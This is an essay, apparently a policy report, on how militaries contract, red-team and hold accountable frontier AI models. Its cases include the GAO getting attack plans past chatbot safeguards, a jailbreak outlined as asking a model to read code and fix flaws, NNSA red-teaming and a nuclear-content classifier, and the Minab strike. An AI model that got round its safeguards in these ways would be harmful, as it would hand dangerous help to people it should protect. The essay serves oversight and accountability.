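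A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full account of how the wrong document had passed through the Pentagon's checks, but stopped replying. Days later the government's lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

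The case shows that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. OpenAI may not have agreed to it, though. The signature of 6 February is the best evidence that it did, but the two sides may have signed a later text with the same number. OpenAI says it never accepted the phrase, while the Pentagon says only that no active contract contains it, which would be true even if an earlier version had.

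It is also unclear which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but the public version of GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the questions that Army veterans wrote for FitzGerald and colleagues, and a military could reasonably want far fewer refusals but still want some. OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. Its amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but the government redacted the whole paragraph beneath it, which could settle much of the argument if released.

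The lawsuit was still worthwhile, because without it the public would not know that the Pentagon had made the request. But if the Pentagon's latest account is right, its officials sent out a draft as a final contract and its lawyer then vouched for it. That should worry legislators who rely on the Pentagon to tell them what its AI contracts say.

### Who may attack a model in use

Testing is the only way to learn how a model fails, since a contract can reveal only what the model is supposed to do. In November 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that safeguards on the commercial versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from producing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). All four developers and their competitors could read about the failure.

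There appears to be no comparable public test of the versions on classified networks. The GAO's result cannot be assumed to apply to them, because a detailed attack plan is a serious fault in a product for the public but may be what a military planner asked for. Someone has to test the military version against the military's own rules, and usually only three groups can do that.

**Cleared company staff** know the model best. OpenAI has not said publicly whether its cleared engineers and safety researchers may red-team a model in use, or whether they may report what they find to colleagues without clearances. Anthropic could test Claude Gov before delivering it but could not see the prompts that later made it fail.

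Government teams can attack the whole system, including the secret documents and tools connected to the model, but they know less about how the model was trained. Their superiors may also want to field the system quickly, so the teams' independence depends on who commands them.

Invited outsiders can take part in red-teaming if the work is unclassified or they have clearances. The Pentagon's AI office has sponsored "bias bounties", contests to find unfair behaviour in AI models, and opened the first to the general public, according to MilitarySpot. The office later ran a more realistic exercise with medical staff.

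When a military downloads an open-weight model and retrains it in secret, the team that retrained it may be the only one able to test the result.

### The exercise with military medical staff

In autumn 2024 the AI office and Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, completed a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot. According to Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), the more than 200 participants were clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advisory chatbot.

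All the participants were volunteers. The organisers told them to imitate real situations, such as summarising a patient's record or asking for clinical advice, but to use fictional patients. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) explains that the organisers also kept the participants anonymous. Recruiting people who do the job was sensible, because a doctor would notice that a summary had left out a drug allergy, whereas an expert in attacking software might not.

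The participants produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics. That number is hard to interpret because the Pentagon did not say how many conversations the participants had, how serious the problems were or how many people had reported the same one. The findings could be 800 minor errors in 100,000 answers, which would be a good result, or 800 dangerous ones in 2,000, which would be a reason to abandon the idea.

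The Pentagon also refused to name the three models. A spokesperson said that the organisers had masked the models' identities to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous during the evaluation. Masking is good practice during testing, because testers might go easier on a brand they like, but that reason no longer applies once the exercise is over. A civilian hospital using one of the same models would have benefited from knowing which faults to look for.

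The AI office planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors. It was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the Pentagon run similar exercises. These were the most useful products of the pilot, because a benchmark lets the next buyer check for faults that earlier testers found. The Pentagon does not appear to have published either, or to have reported a similar exercise on intelligence analysis or targeting. An exercise on those subjects would require participants with security clearances, but the military employs many people who have them.

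### Testing what Claude knows about nuclear weapons

Only people who know secret information can recognise certain faults in an AI model. If a chatbot explains how to build part of a nuclear weapon, an ordinary tester may not know whether the explanation is accurate, and an expert who does know may be forbidden to say. Anthropic therefore asked the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for help.

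The agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed it was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The testers wanted to know whether the public could use Claude to help make a weapon, so their results provide little evidence about its reliability in military work.

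The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of secret testing leading to a change in a public model. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency based the list on what its testers had learned but wrote it at a classification level it could share with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless.

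The two sides then had to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or customers' data. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. They repeated the process to improve the classifier. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

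These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Real users rarely discuss nuclear weapons, so even a tiny rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. When Anthropic applied the classifier to a portion of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A further step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

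Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude would not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute. She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. A model might still help someone by assembling public information. But her objection is hard to answer because neither side appears to have said publicly what the NNSA's testers found, so outsiders can see how well the classifier works but can't tell how much danger there was for it to prevent.

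The arrangement also depended on good relations between the company and the government. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. It is not publicly known whether the red-teaming continued. A dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons had put at risk nuclear safety work that neither side had objected to.

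### What happens to a fault once someone finds it

Suppose an intelligence analyst on a classified network finds that a model misreads any report with a certain kind of table. The analyst's example includes classified text, so the record of the fault is classified too. An official must find someone at the developer with the right clearance, and that person must recreate the fault with unclassified text, because most of the engineers who could fix it cannot see the original. If that works, the developer can train a new version, but the analyst's office will keep using the old one until the Pentagon has tested and installed the new one.

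A classified finding can reach the developer and other customers and lead to a fix in the public version, as the nuclear work showed, but only if someone with authority removes the secrets from it. If the fault cannot be described without revealing secrets, the developer may fix it only in the military's version, or may never learn of it.

Officials can withhold details even when they want a developer to act. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

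Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was behind the order and concluded that other companies' models could do the same. This is only Anthropic's account, and the government may have known something more serious. But a developer that has to guess which report the government is worried about can't easily correct the problem.

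The government can also learn of faults from a company's model. A US official told reporters that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during joint tests (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The public had first heard of the tests 12 days earlier, when Senator Mark Warner mentioned them at a Senate banking committee hearing. Warner said that the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment. The tests took place while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk, so the two sides of a bad relationship can still cooperate on finding faults if both want to.

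| Channel | Who can red-team the version in use | Where a finding can go |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contracting | Government teams, and cleared company staff if the contract allows | To the developer if officials share it, then to other customers in a new version |
| Commercial licensing | Anyone, if the military uses the public version; otherwise the customer and vendor | Straight to the developer, which can fix a hosted model for everyone |
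| Government laboratory | Laboratory staff, government teams and people they invite | To the laboratory's superiors; to the original developer only if they still work together |
| Civil-military fusion | The military, its contractors and universities it hires | To the contractor; possibly never to the developer |

Licensing a hosted commercial model is the best way for a military to get faults corrected, because the most people can look for them and one repair reaches every user. Open-weight models attract as many testers, but each user has to install repairs themselves. A Chinese military unit using DeepSeek, for example, would have to notice that a newer version had fixed a fault and then replace its own altered copy.

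### Whether secrecy is worth its cost

Some secrecy about faults saves lives. If painting a certain pattern on a truck made a targeting tool mistake it for an ambulance, an enemy that learned of the fault could disguise all its trucks. Users' prompts are sensitive too, since an analyst's questions reveal what the analyst does not know. The flaws that Mythos found in classified networks would have been very valuable to a foreign intelligence service before anyone repaired them.

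This choice is harder because many customers use the same underlying model. A trick that works on the military's version of Gemini may also work on a hospital's or a bank's, so publishing it would endanger more people, but so would keeping it from Google. This is a reason to tell the developer quickly and the public later, as security researchers commonly do with ordinary software.

It is hard to measure how much secrecy harms safety. No public study compares how long faults last in classified and commercial versions of the same model, and the necessary data would be classified. Faults probably last longer in classified versions, because fewer people are looking for them and each repair needs more approvals. But an enemy also has fewer opportunities to find them.

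Much of what remains hidden has little to do with protecting operations. An enemy would probably gain little from knowing the names of three chatbots in a medical exercise or which tests OpenAI must run. Legislators have similar complaints about secrecy outside the military. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers criticised the White House's approach as "ad-hoc" in August 2026, as it worked with AI companies on secret safety measures.

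Several proposals would let more people look for faults without immediately publishing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon red-team models before deploying them and keep a repository of benchmarks. If the repository were open to every service, the Navy could turn a fault it discovered into a test for the Army's next purchase, sharing only the test and keeping the original incident secret.

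*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies. It compares them to the Pentagon staff who already work in contractors' factories and watch weapons being built. The examiners could see faults that a company would prefer to hide, but they would be less useful for faults that appear only after a model reaches a classified network, unless they had clearances and permission to examine it there.

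OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of frontier developers, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI described the group as a forum for dialogue on capabilities, privacy and national security, but did not say whether members would share reports of faults. If they did, a warning about one model could reach the makers of others.

These plans mostly don't require the military to tell the developer about the faults it finds. The October 2026 Senate bill would give large contractors seven days to report a serious vulnerability to the Pentagon, but public accounts of it mention no deadline for the Pentagon to report one to them. Congress could require the Pentagon to give a developer's cleared staff a usable description of any serious fault within a fixed time, and let a senior official delay a report that would expose an operation. The official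 would have to record the reason, so that an inspector with a clearance could later check whether the delay had protected the operation or only prevented embarrassment.

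## Who answers when a military AI system causes harm?

A rule that makes the Pentagon report faults to developers helps only if someone finds the fault before it hurts anybody. After a military AI system has caused harm, accountability depends on who must explain what happened, to whom, what records can be used to check the explanation, and what consequences follow if they were at fault. When a soldier shoots a bystander, the soldier must explain why to a commander or a military court. The court can check the explanation against radio logs and witness accounts, and it can send the soldier to prison.

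When a military system uses a frontier model, more people each know part of why a harm happened. The developer knows how it trained the model, the integrator knows which databases it connected, and the commander knows why the attack went ahead. The defense secretary or minister answers to the legislature for the commander but not for the companies. Courts can question any of them, but only if someone has the right to sue or prosecute.

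### What Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

The evidence on Venezuela is thin. Toh and Ayoub write that US forces "reportedly used" Claude in the January attack and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, but don't say what for. "Used" could describe either summarising background documents or helping to plan the raid.

More detail has emerged about Claude's use in Iran, where the US campaign began on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the model. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's finding that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Target identification is the most serious of these uses and the least clear. It could mean proposing a building to attack, or matching a name in an intelligence report to a building already on a list,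 and neither would mean that Claude approved an attack.

Claude did this work inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that military staff use Maven to plan strikes in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, and that some of Maven's data comes from language models such as Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven identified the most important targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. But Maven contains much other software, so a statement about Maven does not show which part of the work Claude did.

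Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Both could be partly right if other software produced the list and Claude ranked or described the targets. The Decoder was relaying earlier reports, and the source had a reason to protect Anthropic. Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it is unclear how anyone at the company could have been sure what Claude did.

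### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 120 children to at least 175 people, most of them children. The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings that Just Security describes as a lawful military target. Public information showed that there was a school on the site, and satellite images showed its new walls and separate entrance.

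By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States carried out the strike, two officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Officers at Central Command created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times account relayed by Futurism. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. According to The Decoder's summary of a later Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military's systems did not share the analyst's note with the people choosing targets.

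The same inquiry was examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told the Times that, whatever the inquiry found, the bombing was "human error", and Semafor's sources also blamed people rather than AI. These sources all spoke anonymously in the first weeks of the investigation, and the Pentagon has not released its findings, so their statements do not establish what part, if any, AI played.

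"Human error" is also too broad an answer. If no model handled the school's entry in the database, the fault lies with the people who failed to update or check it. If Maven passed the old entry to an officer without showing its age, Palantir and the officials who approved the system need to explain why. If a model recommended the school as a target, investigators would need to know who had tested it for that job. These accounts don't establish that Claude recommended the school. Investigators should be able to tell which of these happened from the system's logs, if the military kept them.

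According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, but said that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because "a human made that final call, not Claude". He is probably right about the contract, whose limit on weapons covered only fully autonomous ones. But staying within the contract would not show that Claude performed well, because a person can make the final decision and still rely on a model's mistake.

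In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and that it amounted to a war crime. The mission said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and US officials had not answered the mission's requests for information. But the mission was mainly investigating Iran's own human rights record, and it accused Iran of crimes against humanity in the same report, so it is hard to dismiss the mission as a defender of the Iranian government.

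The mission also concluded that US forces meant to hit the school building and had not missed a military one next door, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), written for Antiwar.com, an outlet that opposes US military interventions. This does not mean that they knew it was a school. The mission named the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and its finding is compatible with the account of outdated data, because an officer can hit the intended building and be wrong about what it is.

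### Responsibility under the laws of war

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do in war, whatever software they use, and this is the simplest answer to the worry that AI leaves nobody responsible. If the strike broke the laws of war, the United States owes reparation even if nobody can establish which officer, database or program caused the mistake.

Making a powerful state pay is much harder. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, partly under a 1955 treaty with the United States. In 1996 the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. The US has since withdrawn from the treaty, so Iran would find it harder to bring a similar case over Minab.

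The law requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and they must be judged on the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who checks carefully and is still deceived has not broken this rule. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument is strong if recent images were easy to obtain, and planners of a first-day attack probably had more time to look at them than a pilot chasing a moving vehicle would.

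The same test applies to an officer who relies on a model. A model's recommendation does not excuse the officer from making a feasible check. A tool that finds targets in minutes may also leave people with far more to check. Toh and Ayoub warn that commanders, who are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets themselves, may become too willing to accept them.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. An AI model cannot commit one, and an officer who honestly trusted a model's bad recommendation may not have had the state of mind that most war crimes require. Prosecutors would then have to look at the commander's own conduct, such as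 fielding a tool the commander knew was unreliable. US military law also punishes neglect of duty, which is easier to prove than a war crime but carries much lighter penalties.

Few courts could hear such a case. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or if the UN Security Council, where the US has a veto, referred the matter. That leaves the US military to prosecute its own members. In August 2021 a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. According to ProPublica, then defense secretary Lloyd Austin apologised, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

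### Why the victims could probably not sue

Families of people killed abroad have almost no chance of suing the US government in its own courts. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits against the government for negligence, excludes claims arising from combat in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country.

Suing the companies would be nearly as hard. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from many design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers that only the maker knew about. This defence fits frontier models poorly, because the Pentagon does not write precise specifications for Claude or GPT. But the warning requirement is useful because it gives developers a legal reason to tell the military about known faults.

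A second protection covers harm caused in combat. Relatives of passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued both the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defense system. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit dismissed all the claims, reasoning that since the law shielded the government from suits over combat, it should shield the companies too. Aegis was a computer system that gave its crew information about a possible target, so the case is a close precedent for Maven. Judges may be less protective of a contractor that did something the military had not authorised.

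Even a family that overcame these obstacles would have to prove what the model did, and the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

### What a vendor can do about a breach

If the military broke a usage limit, the vendor could complain, stop supplying the model or claim damages. Under an ordinary federal contract, the vendor takes its claim to the contracting officer and can then appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims. That court mostly awards money and would not normally order a military operation to stop. The Pentagon's prototype agreements fall outside much of this system, so the vendor's rights under them depend more on the disputes clause it negotiated.

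A vendor that supplies the military through an integrator is in an even weaker position. When the Pentagon used Claude through Palantir, Anthropic's agreement was with Palantir, so Anthropic would normally have had to pursue Palantir, its business partner, for something the Pentagon had done.

It is also hard to say what the vendor has lost. If an agency breached the contract by using a model to profile Americans, the vendor might be embarrassed, but the real harm would be to the people profiled, who are not parties to the contract. The vendor's more serious threat is to end the agreement, but the appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic means that a vendor that insists on its terms may be barred from military work.

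The military has little legal claim against a developer whose model gave bad advice unless the contract guaranteed a standard of accuracy. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't do this, because it only covers how the military may use the model.

### Fewer people to investigate

Explaining a strike requires investigators, and the Pentagon has lost many of its specialists in civilian harm. In 2022 it adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent and respond to such harm. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the others. Officials then proposed major changes to the plan. Hegseth had announced no decision on them by April 2026. By then, however, parts of the Pentagon had already stopped funding a shared database on civilian harm and holding meetings of the plan's steering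 committee, and had lost or reassigned many civilian-harm staff.

The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might therefore be failing to follow a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy did not agree that he needed a plan to ensure compliance. An inspector general can publish findings and repeat recommendations, but cannot force a defense secretary to hire staff.

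The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including the one in Minab. Meanwhile, the center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Such a tool could help the nine staff read more reports, but people would need to check its output, and the center no longer has enough staff to do that.

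Hegseth polled his top commanders before cutting the civilian-protection programme, and they unanimously objected, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that some of the programme may return. The commanders' objection is good evidence of the programme's value, because they had to deal with any delays it caused.

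*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the 2022 plan called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. A current map of Minab should have included the school, though the full programme might still not have saved it. Allam also reports that the administration fired inspectors general and lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force.

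The Pentagon still reports some civilian deaths. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, but the count left out everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

### Congress and the missing report

A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". Neither gave a full account, and by mid-September the United States had not formally accepted responsibility.

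The Senate Armed Services Committee's June defense bill would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon releases certain information on its operations, according to Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*. According to Amnesty, the committee wanted the Minab investigation, two investigations of strikes in Yemen and unedited videos of the boat strikes. The penalty is small, but it falls on the person withholding the information and does not take money from the troops. The bill has not become law.

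In July, lawmakers again demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The investigation had begun in March and had included interviews with service members involved in the strike, but the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN's reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In mid-October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), from the left-wing news site Common Dreams. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December.

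### The four questions in each channel

| Channel | Who must explain | To whom | On what record | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contracting | The commander and defense secretary; the companies as far as their contracts require | Military superiors, inspectors general and Congress; the companies to the Pentagon | Military logs, contract papers and the companies' test results, mostly secret | Discipline, budget cuts or a lost contract; damages for victims are unlikely |
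| Commercial licensing | The same officials; the developer for faults in its product | The same bodies; the developer also to its other customers | The vendor's logs if it hosts the model; only the user's for open-weight models | The vendor can close an account, but cannot recall open weights |
| Government laboratory | The laboratory's head, the commander and the minister | Military superiors and the legislature | The laboratory's own logs and tests | Discipline or budget cuts; there may be no vendor to penalise |
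| Civil-military fusion | The military unit and its contractor | The military and the Party | State files closed to outsiders | Internal punishment or a procurement ban |

Responsibility is easiest to trace when a government laboratory builds the system. If France's defense AI agency built a faulty targeting tool, the agency's director would answer to the minister, who could not blame a company's training methods unless the tool relied on a company's model. But the minister would also control most of the record of what happened. In China, victims have no independent court or legislature to turn to.

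When a military acquires AI through defense contracting or commercial licensing, the companies may hold evidence that the military would prefer not to disclose. That evidence is useful only if an investigator can demand it. Congress can summon a developer's chief executive, but an executive who cannot see how the military used the model can tell Congress little.

### Whether a vendor adds a check or blurs responsibility

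Supporters of vendor involvement can point to what the public has learned from it. Anthropic's lawsuit made emails and contract terms public, and when the company asked about the Maduro raid, it showed that a supplier may ask what its product was used for. OpenAI's cleared engineers could notice a fault before anyone acts on it. No one in a purely military system has the same mix of technical knowledge and independence from the chain of command.

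Critics reply that such engineers are not independent. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. She thought this cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have imposed. An engineer who helped set up a targeting tool would be a valuable witness after a strike that went wrong, but might also be to blame for it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that letting AI companies judge risks on which lives depend is a "subversion of democratic processes".

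The Minab case partly supports the critics. Officials blamed human error, Amodei pointed to the human who made the final decision, and neither he nor the public could find out whether Claude had been involved. Each company and agency could give a defensible account of its own part without anyone explaining the event as a whole.

But removing the vendor would not have updated the database or released the Pentagon's report. Involving a vendor makes responsibility unclear mainly when the vendor's duties are vague. A contract could require the developer and integrator to preserve test results and logs and give them to investigators, while leaving the commander fully answerable for the attack. For a strike like the one in Minab, the logs would need to record which system supplied the coordinates, how old the underlying information was and who checked it. The Senate committee's bill would require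 a record of each target selection, but if only the Pentagon kept that record, the Pentagon would still decide who could read it.
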